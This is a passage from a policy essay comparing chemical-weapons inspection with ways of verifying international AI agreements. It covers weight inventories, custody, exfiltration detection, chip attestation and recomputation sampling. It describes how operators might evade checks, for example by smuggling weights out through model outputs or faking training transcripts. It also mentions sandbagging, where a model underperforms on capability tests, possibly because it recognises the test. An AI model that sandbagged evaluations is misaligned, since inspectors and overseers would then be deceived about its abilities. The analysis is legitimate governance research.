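2. Copying a file removes nothing from the stock.
3. A correct inventory of weights therefore tells an inspector nothing about whether someone has made further copies.

Suppose a company starts the year with 40 authorised copies of a controlled model on its servers, makes 10 more and deletes 8. The inspector expects 42 copies and finds 42. If an employee has also put a copy on a disk at home, the inspector still finds 42. The count would match the records however many illicit copies the employee kept at home. Better measurement would not help, because the servers hold exactly what the records say they hold.

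*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article from AI Frontiers, also contrasts nuclear technology, which depends on finite raw materials found in a limited number of places, with technical knowledge and trained models, which people can copy and share without limit. The article adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available.

Missing material does expose diversion, but the plutonium figures show the limits. The loss has to exceed the measurement error, and someone has to have entered the material in the books. If the thiodiglycol plant makes 80 tonnes, records 75 and diverts the other 5, the books still balance. To catch this, an inspector has to compare the recorded output with something such as deliveries of raw materials or the plant's capacity.

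Copying a file removes nothing, but a program has to read it, and a terabyte of data has to travel over a cable or on a disk that somebody carries. Each step can leave a trace in an access log, a traffic record or a camera recording. These traces are less dependable than a shortfall in a chemical stockpile, which is still there when an inspector arrives a year later. A log shows a copy only if the right machine was recording at the time, nobody has altered the record since, and someone knows what to look for.

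The conclusion is therefore slightly too strong. An inventory of weights tells inspectors which machines and connections to watch. It also gives them a rule to enforce, because a copy found anywhere else is a violation, whatever the holder says about its purpose. In arms control terms, the count can establish that a declaration is correct, but it contributes almost nothing to showing that the declaration is complete, because inspectors can't infer from a correct count that no other copies exist.

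### How much the difference matters

Even a truthful chemical inventory does not guarantee lasting disarmament, because a state that has declared and destroyed its whole stock can always make more. But producing a new stock takes months of work, far longer than the minutes needed to copy a model. Making fresh sarin is more like training a new model than copying an existing one.

A related reply is that no inventory of any kind has ever been proved complete. Syria's declaration to the OPCW turned out to be false, and the nuclear record is similar. Baker finds that the IAEA's older safeguards, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Each secret programme was uncovered by other means or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Governments responded to Iraq by giving the agency stronger powers, and Baker knows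 of no major failure since then where those powers apply.

This reply is right that completeness is a problem for every kind of arms control, but it leaves out how material accounts make a secret supply harder to get. If inspectors are likely to notice plutonium missing from a declared plant, a state that wants a secret supply has to build a second chain of facilities, with its own fuel, staff and imports. That is expensive, and satellites or informers may reveal it. An inventory of weights doesn't force a cheat to build anything comparable, and the declared data centre remains the easiest place to get an undeclared copy.

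Nobody can verify the number of copies, so the more promising reply is to rely on custody, meaning control over who can access them. Governments have long protected secret documents this way. An intelligence service can't prove that no one has photographed a document, so it numbers the copies, restricts who may read them and searches bags at the door. Banks keep cryptographic keys, which are far shorter than any model and so even easier to copy, in tamper-resistant devices that use a key on request without revealing it. These arrangements fail now and then, sometimes badly, but they work often enough that banks and governments depend on them.

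Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, two specialists in nuclear policy, are more sceptical about the comparison. In a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian, they write that nuclear material can be tracked and accounted for much more fully than the components of AI. They add that states built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives develop most AI, and that AI is spreading through nearly every part of the economy. An inventory of AI holdings would therefore be harder to take and would need many more people to cooperate.

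Their essay also questions how much the nuclear accounts achieved. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan got the bomb anyway. This record is discouraging for AI, which would start with worse accounts than the nuclear system had. But it also suggests that accurate accounts were never the main thing holding states back. If so, poor accounts of model weights would seriously weaken an agreement but might not make it fail, provided that states have other ways of putting pressure on each other.

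### What an AI declaration could list

The forms for declaring chemicals can be adapted fairly well to AI. For each controlled model, a developer could give the hash of the weights, the number of parameters, the training compute, the results of capability tests and any parent models. It could also list each place that stores a full copy, with the number of copies and the reason for keeping them there. The declaration could also name the people and devices that hold the keys for decrypting the weights, and the outside companies that run the model for customers.

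Training runs and data centres belong on the list too. The Schedule 2 rules on planned activities would suit training, because developers usually arrange large runs months ahead. A developer could report the chips, the expected compute and the dates in advance, report late additions a few days before starting, and confirm the actual figures afterwards. The parties could also borrow the tenfold gap between the thresholds for declaration and inspection. They might require a report on any run above 10²⁴ operations but send inspectors only above 10²⁵, so that the inspectorate knows about developers just below the inspection threshold.

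Some of these entries would check each other. Nobody can copy an hour of a chip's time, so computing capacity behaves more like plutonium than like a file, and something close to a material balance is possible. Take the data centre with 20,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second. Over a year it can carry out about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the operator declares 130 days of training, the equivalent of 205 days spent answering users, and 15 days of maintenance. That leaves 15 days unexplained:

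20,000 × 400 trillion × 15 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

A 4% gap in the account could therefore hide a whole training run at the level where inspections would begin. The reprocessing plant has the same problem, and the remedy is similar: closing the books more often and measuring each use more exactly. The computing balance could help inspectors find undeclared training, but it would not help them find a stolen copy running on someone else's chips unless those chips were also in the accounts.

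States might refuse to say where their data centres are. Baker thinks this objection is manageable, since nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A list of places that store weights is more sensitive. A missile base can be defended to some extent even when its location is known, but a list of servers and key holders would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The parties might deposit the detailed list in sealed form and give the inspectorate only a hash of it. They would open particular entries during an inspection, and inspectors could use the hash to check that nobody had changed them since the deposit.

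### Keeping weights in known hands

An inventory is more useful when it is short. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model. Its main recommendations include gathering all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. But a company that serves users all over the world wants copies in many data centres near them. The report defines five levels of security and concludes that the highest, which should withstand the most capable states, is not yet achievable.

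Encrypted weights are unreadable without a key, so the holder can worry less about stray copies of the file and concentrate on a handful of keys. If special hardware generates the keys and never releases them, the inventory becomes a list of physical devices, which an inspector can count and seal. The weights are still exposed when a chip decrypts them for use. Some recent chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside a protected area of the processor, but this protection depends on the chip's design, and researchers have broken earlier products of this kind.

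Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes model weights slow to copy out because the files are so large. Inspections under the nuclear treaty START I also relied on size. Wasil and colleagues describe how American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors stayed around the clock at certain missile facilities and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a restricted item, while small vans could pass freely. If a data centre limits the link out of the machines holding the weights to one million bits per second, copying out a terabyte takes about 93 days. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate of outgoing data and that it required a second person's approval for access to weights.

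Unlike a missile, however, a file can be smuggled out in many small pieces. The busiest channel out of a data centre is often the model's answers to users. If a service sends out 100 billion tokens of text a day, at about 4 bytes each, that is 400 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte every two and a half days. An intruder who controlled the servers might try to hide pieces of the weights in this stream, which the operator can't shut off without closing the business.

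Roy Rinberg and colleagues address this problem in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). In their defence, a separate, trusted machine repeats some of the work. It runs the same model on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and checks whether the model could really have produced the answer that was sent out. Even genuine answers don't always match exactly, because tiny differences in the order of calculations sometimes change a word. The researchers measured how much genuine answers vary and flagged any answer outside that range. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their detector cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, with false alarms in 0.01% of cases. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so the two and a half days in the example above would become at least 500 days.

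The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested only models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The method covers just one channel, and does not address an employee copying the model to a disk or a flaw in the storage management software. A thief willing to accept a compressed, slightly worse model would also have less data to move. The 500 days help only if someone notices the intruder in that time.

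All these measures, however strong, protect the holder against thieves, but the other parties to a treaty may suspect the holder itself. A company's own staff administer its logs, keys and outgoing connections, so if the company, or a government behind it, decides to hide an extra copy, the people in charge of custody will help. Foreign inspectors would need some control of their own, such as seals on the storage machines, monitoring equipment on the cables, or a key that works only when the host and the inspectorate both take part. States have accepted seals and cameras in civilian nuclear plants, but they may not let foreigners hold half the key to their best AI models, and I would not expect it of a state that uses the model for defence.

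### What developers must already report by law

LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks. The first laws to require declarations have been domestic and regional. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers must report.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
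|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Any | Fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main deadline | Notify the model within two weeks | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Report a safety incident within 72 hours |
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

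The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would fall just below the American thresholds. Later training could still push it over California's threshold, which also counts the operations used in fine-tuning.

The EU's rule is the closest to a chemical declaration. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers the number of parameters, the training compute and the energy used, and hand it over on request. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

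The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to it, including to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall is effective for a model that people use through the developer's own service, but for an open-weight model it would only stop the developer from distributing it further, without removing the copies already downloaded.

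The EU's notification duty doesn't cover most derived models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the most important ones for an arms-control agreement to cover.

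California's law mainly covers plans and accidents. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law counts theft of the weights or unauthorised access to them as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results. A developer that discovers someone has stolen a copy of the weights may therefore have no duty under this provision to tell the state if no one has yet been hurt. New York's law, which the legislature amended to resemble California's, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

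None of these laws requires a developer to tell the government where the copies of a model are. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, comes closest. Its security measures include an internal register of all the devices and places that store a model's unreleased weights, along with encryption and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. The register stays with the company. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, declined to sign the code.

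## Inspecting declared sites

A developer's register of its copies, like a state's list of its chemical plants, is only a claim until someone from outside checks it. The OPCW checks states' lists by sending small teams of inspectors to declared sites. For AI, researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check a data centre, and a few groups have built and tested parts of the equipment.

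### A routine inspection at a chemical plant

The OPCW can visit only a fraction of the plants that members declare. Schedule 2 sites receive a first inspection and then further ones at intervals that depend on the risk each site poses. Under the treaty, the OPCW chooses at random among plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals or ordinary organic chemicals, weighting the choice by region and by what it knows about each plant.

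The host state gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 site, and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. For the other plants, it gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours. Five days' warning would give a cheating state time to prepare, so the visits mainly confirm what honest members have reported. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the process as a confidence-building measure.

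When the inspectors arrive, the plant's managers brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the work done there and the safety rules. The inspectors then walk through the plant, following the materials from delivery through the reactors to waste treatment. They look for anything that doesn't fit the declaration, such as a reactor lined to withstand highly corrosive ingredients at a plant that has declared none. At a Schedule 2 site they also go through the production, purchase and stock records to get the figures for a material balance. At the other plants they see records only if they and the host agree that this would help.

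The inspectors may also ask for a sample and analyse it on site. Plant staff normally draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and can keep a duplicate. The inspectors' portable instrument first separates the mixture by how quickly each component travels through a long, thin tube. It then breaks the molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. The pattern of masses is nearly unique for many substances, and software compares it with a reference library of chemicals relevant to the treaty.

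A plant's other ingredients may be trade secrets, so the inspectors can run the software in a restricted mode that reports only matches with the library. If the sample contains a secret solvent and no listed chemical, they learn only that nothing matched.

The team gives the host state its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. It completes a factual report within ten days, and the host state can add comments before the report goes to the Director-General.

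The OPCW carried out five routine inspections in Britain in 2025. Three were at plants making ordinary organic chemicals, and the inspectors took and analysed samples at one of them. The other two were at the defence laboratory at Porton Down, which has Britain's only declared facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and a site for storing and destroying old chemical weapons. All five ended without unresolved issues, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Sixty-six British organisations had declared production of ordinary organic chemicals, so at three visits a year the OPCW would need 22 years to visit them all.

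In the OPCW (2025) budget decision, members approved 210 inspections of industry and other permitted activities worldwide for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The organisation also used the figure of 241 before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Indian delegation pressed for a return to that figure in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), as did the UK government in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). The 2027 figure could still change, because CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision on the draft 2027 budget dated 7 October 2026.

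Members set aside €33.2 million for verification in 2026, which also has to cover checks on the destruction of weapons. In their decision, they asked for enough inspectors to carry out the planned visits but did not set a number.

### Shavit's plan for a data centre

An inspector learns much less from walking through a data centre than from walking through a chemical plant. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and the two jobs differ at most in code and data. The building also looks the same after a training run as it did before.

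Most later proposals build on a scheme from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model of the time. Each chip keeps traces of its work for inspectors to find later. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and saves the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores this snapshot, and the chip keeps only a hash of it or sends the hash to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand.

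The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors then select chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes stored on them, and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must produce a transcript of training that would have led to the weights the hash was computed from. A host that doesn't want foreigners in its data centre could send the selected servers to a neutral site with their storage removed.

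Shavit calculated how many chips the inspectors would have to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips involved will hold at least one from any given 30 days. Inspectors who examine 771 randomly chosen chips over the year have a 90% chance of finding one that took part. Snapshots from before the run crosses the legal limit don't prove a violation, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

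He also estimated the staff needed to detect runs of this size worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock of such chips in 2022. The number of checks grows with both the number of chips and their speed, so the estimate needs regular updating.

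The scheme has some large gaps, most of which Shavit points out himself. Many chips already sold lack the security features it needs. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and some would have to be exempt until someone can reliably tell that work apart from training. Nobody had found a dependable way to check a transcript. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods with false transcripts, and a state might be willing to spend more on faking one than the training had cost.

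### Counting chips and watching the cables

A data-centre inspection would probably start with a count of the hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools used by nuclear inspectors. Its counterpart to the itemised list of nuclear material at a plant is a confidential inventory of chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the inventory, and for the data centre with 20,000 chips they would need to open only a random sample of its 2,500 eight-chip servers. Krawec thinks this would be hard to put into practice for now because no international body can demand such an inventory. The count also helps only if someone tracks chips after they leave the factory.

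The inspectors would then need to find out what the chips have been doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to describe six layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. The other three use equipment at the data centre.

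One layer uses security features inside the chips, much as Shavit proposed. It could leave the smallest margin of error, but everyone has to trust the companies that design and make the chips, and insecure chips may have to be replaced.

Another layer monitors the network, since chips that train a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap, a device on the cable, intercepts this traffic so that equipment vetted by both sides can compare it with the operator's declared work. Inspectors could also seal or limit some cables so that separate groups of chips can't join in one large training run. Shavit suggested such limits for chips reserved for teaching and small research projects, but left open how an inspector would confirm afterwards that nobody had rewired them.

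The remaining equipment layer uses sensors such as power meters. Analysts can estimate how much computing a data centre did from the electricity it drew, then check whether the declared work adds up to that total. This would provide an outside measurement for the computing balance in the previous section, which otherwise depends on the operator's own logs. However, the analysts need to know how efficiently a given job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

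Taps and sensors have the practical advantage that operators could add some versions to chips they already own. The layers are also meant to be largely independent, so that inspectors would still have other evidence if one chip design had a flaw. This is sensible because every layer is somewhat doubtful. Baker and colleagues say that operators will probably be able to get around the equipment layers until there is much more research and testing.

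### What a chip can attest

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. An inspector checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. With suitable software, the statement can also include a hash of the model weights in memory.

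According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, the company Lucid Computing is developing a system of this kind. Its software runs in a protected area of an AI chip and checks whether a particular model is running there, or whether someone is using the chip for training. It reports only yes or no to the outside world, as the chemical instrument does in its restricted mode. The article gives no error rates, costs or independent test results, so it describes the design but doesn't yet show how well it works.

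Attestation is easy to repeat and could run all year, long after inspectors leave. Its main weakness is that the chip belongs to the party under inspection. Shavit notes that hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections. He therefore combines remote statements with physical inspections, since most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. A positive statement also covers only the chip that produced it, so inspectors still need the chip count to know how many statements to expect.

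### Recomputing a sample

Recomputation means repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match the records. For training, inspectors load one checkpoint, train it on the data that the operator says came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. For inference, they run the declared model on a recorded prompt and compare its answer with the recorded one.

Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work, so inspectors have to sample. Suppose the operator's records divide the work into many segments of equal size, and a share f of them is false. A single random check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f. If the inspectors make n checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

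Probability of picking at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1% and n = 300:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%.

Shavit's calculation for chips has the same form. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, so sampling suits very large sites.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
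|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At a large site, 1% of a year's computing is a large amount. At the data centre with 20,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes up only 0.4% of a year's computing. The inspectors would need about 750 checks for a 95% chance of picking at least one segment from that run.

The formula also makes some strong assumptions. The inspectors must choose segments at random, and only after the operator has handed over hashes of the records, or the operator could correct the segments they are about to check. The records must account for all the work done, because inspectors can't draw a segment that isn't listed. The chip count and the power meters help check that the records are complete. Whether a segment is false must also be independent of how the sample is drawn, so inspectors can't restrict themselves to convenient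 times or servers.

A check must also recognise a false segment when it lands on one. If it does so only half the time, the effective share drops from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks give:

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

Checks can also wrongly flag honest operators. If a check flags 1% of true segments, an entirely honest operator who undergoes 300 checks has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as the chance of catching the cheat in the first example. Inspectors could therefore repeat each flagged check with more data. If the second check also errs 1% of the time, and independently of the first, the honest operator's chance of a confirmed false alarm falls to about 3%. However, the two errors may well have the same cause, such as a quirk of one type of chip.

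### Somewhere to run the checks

Repeating a segment requires loading the developer's weights and training data, which the developer wants to keep from foreign inspectors. To solve this, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the records. Later it loads the real data into the cluster, which checks the data against the hashes, repeats the selected segments, and reports whether the results match.

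One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, centres on a larger version of this idea. States would install special-purpose verification hardware in their ordinary data centres. They would also build a mutually verified data centre, with equipment each side has checked, to run the comparisons without revealing the secrets involved. An existing data centre in either country would be less suitable, because the other side could never be sure what its owner had changed.

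Harack and colleagues at Oxford deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better methods may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve, and that the rules may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They still conclude that states, which can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, could make this technically possible within about five years with serious effort and sustained investment. As of October 2026, no data centre that allows such verification is in operation.

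The size of the trusted cluster greatly affects how long checks take. Suppose the 20,000-chip data centre runs a training job on all its chips for 130 days, and the inspectors have a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips of the same type. The cluster takes 20 minutes to repeat one minute of the job, so 300 one-minute checks take 100 hours.

But the inspectors can start only where the operator saved a checkpoint. If each checkpoint takes 10 terabytes (the weights plus the training program's running totals), saving one every minute for 130 days would fill about 1.9 million terabytes. Saving one every hour would fill only about 31,000 terabytes, but the inspectors would then have to repeat whole hours of training, and the same 300 checks would occupy the cluster for 250 days.

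The parties would have to settle somewhere between these two, or accept fewer checks. Shavit expects the cost of verification to grow in line with the operator's total computing, and thinks operators would put up with an extra 1% far more readily than 20%.

### When honest results differ

Recomputation isn't simple, because chips often don't repeat their work exactly. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because rounding removes each small addition, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. In a data centre, the order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling.

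A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

One remedy is to make the computation repeatable. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes software that generates text as usual, checks it, and redoes the parts that fail. Operators can turn this on only for the requests that need it, and the paper names auditing as one such use. Inspectors could then test whether two answers are identical. However, as Karvonen and colleagues point out about an earlier method for exact repetition, this works when the chips and software stay the same, and real services often use several kinds of both.

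Their own method allows for differences and measures whether they are small enough. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Commonly used software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator discloses the seed, the inspector can generate the same numbers, and an honest operator's result can differ from the inspector's only through rounding.

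The inspector runs the declared model over the recorded text and, for each token, calculates:

Gap = highest total − total of the token that the operator reported.

Suppose the inspector's two best candidate tokens have totals of 7.32 and 7.30. If the operator reported the second, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the operator reported a token whose total is 3.10, the gap is 4.22, and something else is probably wrong. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range found on honest systems.

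Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, setting their tests to a false alarm rate of 1%. When the operator was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit compression of a model's weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes when honest operators used two different types of chip, but it could when the inspector's equipment matched the operator's.

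The method requires nothing extra from the operator except sharing the seed. The inspector has to run the model again, but can process a finished text in one pass, typically three to five times faster than generating it. A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model, but the operator has to save and send extra data. Fingerprints also can't show that the model wrote the text, since an operator could compute valid ones for text from another source.

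*IMMACULATE* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that ordinary rounding errors should follow a stable pattern. It compares a model's output with an ideal calculation at full precision, which makes a swapped or heavily compressed model stand out. The detector for smuggled weights in the previous section depends on the same regularity, so several groups now assume that rounding errors are predictable enough to distinguish from cheating.

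Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger mathematical guarantees and would let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. With another system, a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take roughly 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

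Amodo Design, which Free Times describes alongside Lucid Computing, is also working on recomputation. Its system reruns parts of an AI workload so that outside auditors can confirm that a data centre is running an approved model and not training a new one. The article gives no measurements for either company's system. It notes that both approaches miss training at hidden sites and depend on the inspected party's goodwill.

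The published experiments are closer to what a company's customers need than to what a treaty inspector needs. Karvonen and colleagues can tell whether a service runs the model it advertises. A treaty inspector also needs to know whether chips declared as serving users were sometimes used for training, which requires the computing balance as well. The largest model that Karvonen's group tested was also small by current standards. There is even less evidence for training, and the problem of false transcripts that Shavit described remains serious.

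### What the weights themselves can show

Chemical inspectors can settle some questions by testing a sample, and missile inspectors have had comparable tools. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned only one of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. The article contrasts this with AI, where a model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave.

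Sarin has the same chemical structure whoever analyses it, and decades of toxicology connect that structure with its effects on people. An inspector can read every number in a model's weights and still not know whether the model could help someone make sarin. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to translate those numbers into parts that people can understand, but Help Net Security reports that their findings are not yet generally accepted.

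That leaves testing, in which inspectors put questions to the model and judge its answers. Instruments can reveal a molecule's structure, but a model can perform below its ability on a test, which specialists call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to fail certain questions unless the prompt contains a password, and a sufficiently capable model might sandbag without being trained to if it recognises the test. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. Inspectors can make it harder by first fine-tuning a copy of the model on the subject of the test, to bring out abilities it already has.

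Supporters of verification can reply that inspectors can check how the developer made a model and what the chips are doing with it, so they don't need to read its abilities from its weights. A verified training transcript could show inspectors how much computing went into the model, whether its training text included code for cyberattacks, and how much of the training was by trial and error. They could also confirm that the developer ran the required safety tests on these exact weights, and attestation could show that the same weights are now running in the data centre. Baker and colleagues think that much of the problem under any rule is identifying the models, data and code so that someone can run the right tests on them.

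I find this reply largely convincing. Chemical inspectors work in much the same way. At four of the five British sites in 2025, they relied on tours, records and questions, and did not analyse a sample. A full transcript would also help inspectors detect sandbagging, since deliberately training a model to fail a test should leave traces in the data. It would help less if a model had learned to underperform without anyone intending it.

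The reply leaves part of the problem to the people who write the rules, since a model can meet every threshold and still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept that finding technical rules that achieve what governments want is a separate, unsolved task.

Process checks also apply only where inspectors have access, and Shavit concedes that his scheme does not cover copies of a finished model on other machines.

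## Finding what was not declared

Inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. To find those, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The rules for these inspections are detailed and fairly strict, but inspectors eventually found hidden chemical weapons in Syria by other means.

### How a challenge inspection works

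Under Article IX of the treaty, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member with doubts about another should first ask it for an explanation if it can. The other member has ten days to reply. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* adapts this step for a draft AI treaty and shortens the deadline to five days, though its drafters suspect that even five days may be too long for digital technology.

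A member can skip this step and request an inspection. It sends the request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, identifying the state, the type of site, the rule it thinks the state is breaking, and the information behind its suspicion. It must also mark the site on a diagram, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so a member has to know which buildings it wants inspected and can't ask for a general search of a country.

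The Director-General passes the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. To stop it, three quarters of all Council members (31 of 41) must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

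The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out what happens next. At an undeclared site, the host has to meet these deadlines, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country:

| Hours after arrival | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed a wider one |
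| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | Let the inspectors inside |

At the perimeter, the inspectors log and photograph departing traffic, and may take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. They then negotiate what they will see inside under managed access. If the host keeps an item covered, the host must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the item is unrelated to the accusation. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The Council reviews the final report and decides whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the accuser has abused the procedure. An accuser found to have abused it may have to pay part of the inspection's cost.

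A host can keep inspectors out for up to five days, including the 12 hours' notice. That is often too short to clean up after making a nerve agent, because traces soak into soil and concrete. The owner of a secret data centre could hardly move 20,000 chips in five days without the traffic log showing it, but could erase the records of what the chips had been used for.

Other rules would need changing for AI. The exit checks exempt people on foot and private cars, which is reasonable when inspectors are looking for tonnes of chemicals, but either could carry out a disk. The treaty also lists logging off computer systems as an example of managed access, which at a data centre would hide most of what the inspectors came to see. An AI agreement would have to require operators to preserve their records from the moment they are notified of an inspection.

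### Why nobody has requested one

So far as public records show, no member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of November 2026. The OPCW has practised the procedure, including in a 2001 trial in the United States.

One explanation, from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, is that members don't request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. Syria, which had Russia's support, fits this pattern. However, a patron can't easily block an inspection under the voting rule, since Russia would have needed 30 other Executive Council members to agree. A patron can help more after the inspection, by vetoing action in the UN Security Council. A member that expects a veto may decide that an inspection isn't worth requesting.

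The accuser also takes risks. It has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an informant. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim that they have cleared it, even if the weapons were just outside the area they searched. The accused state may also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser.

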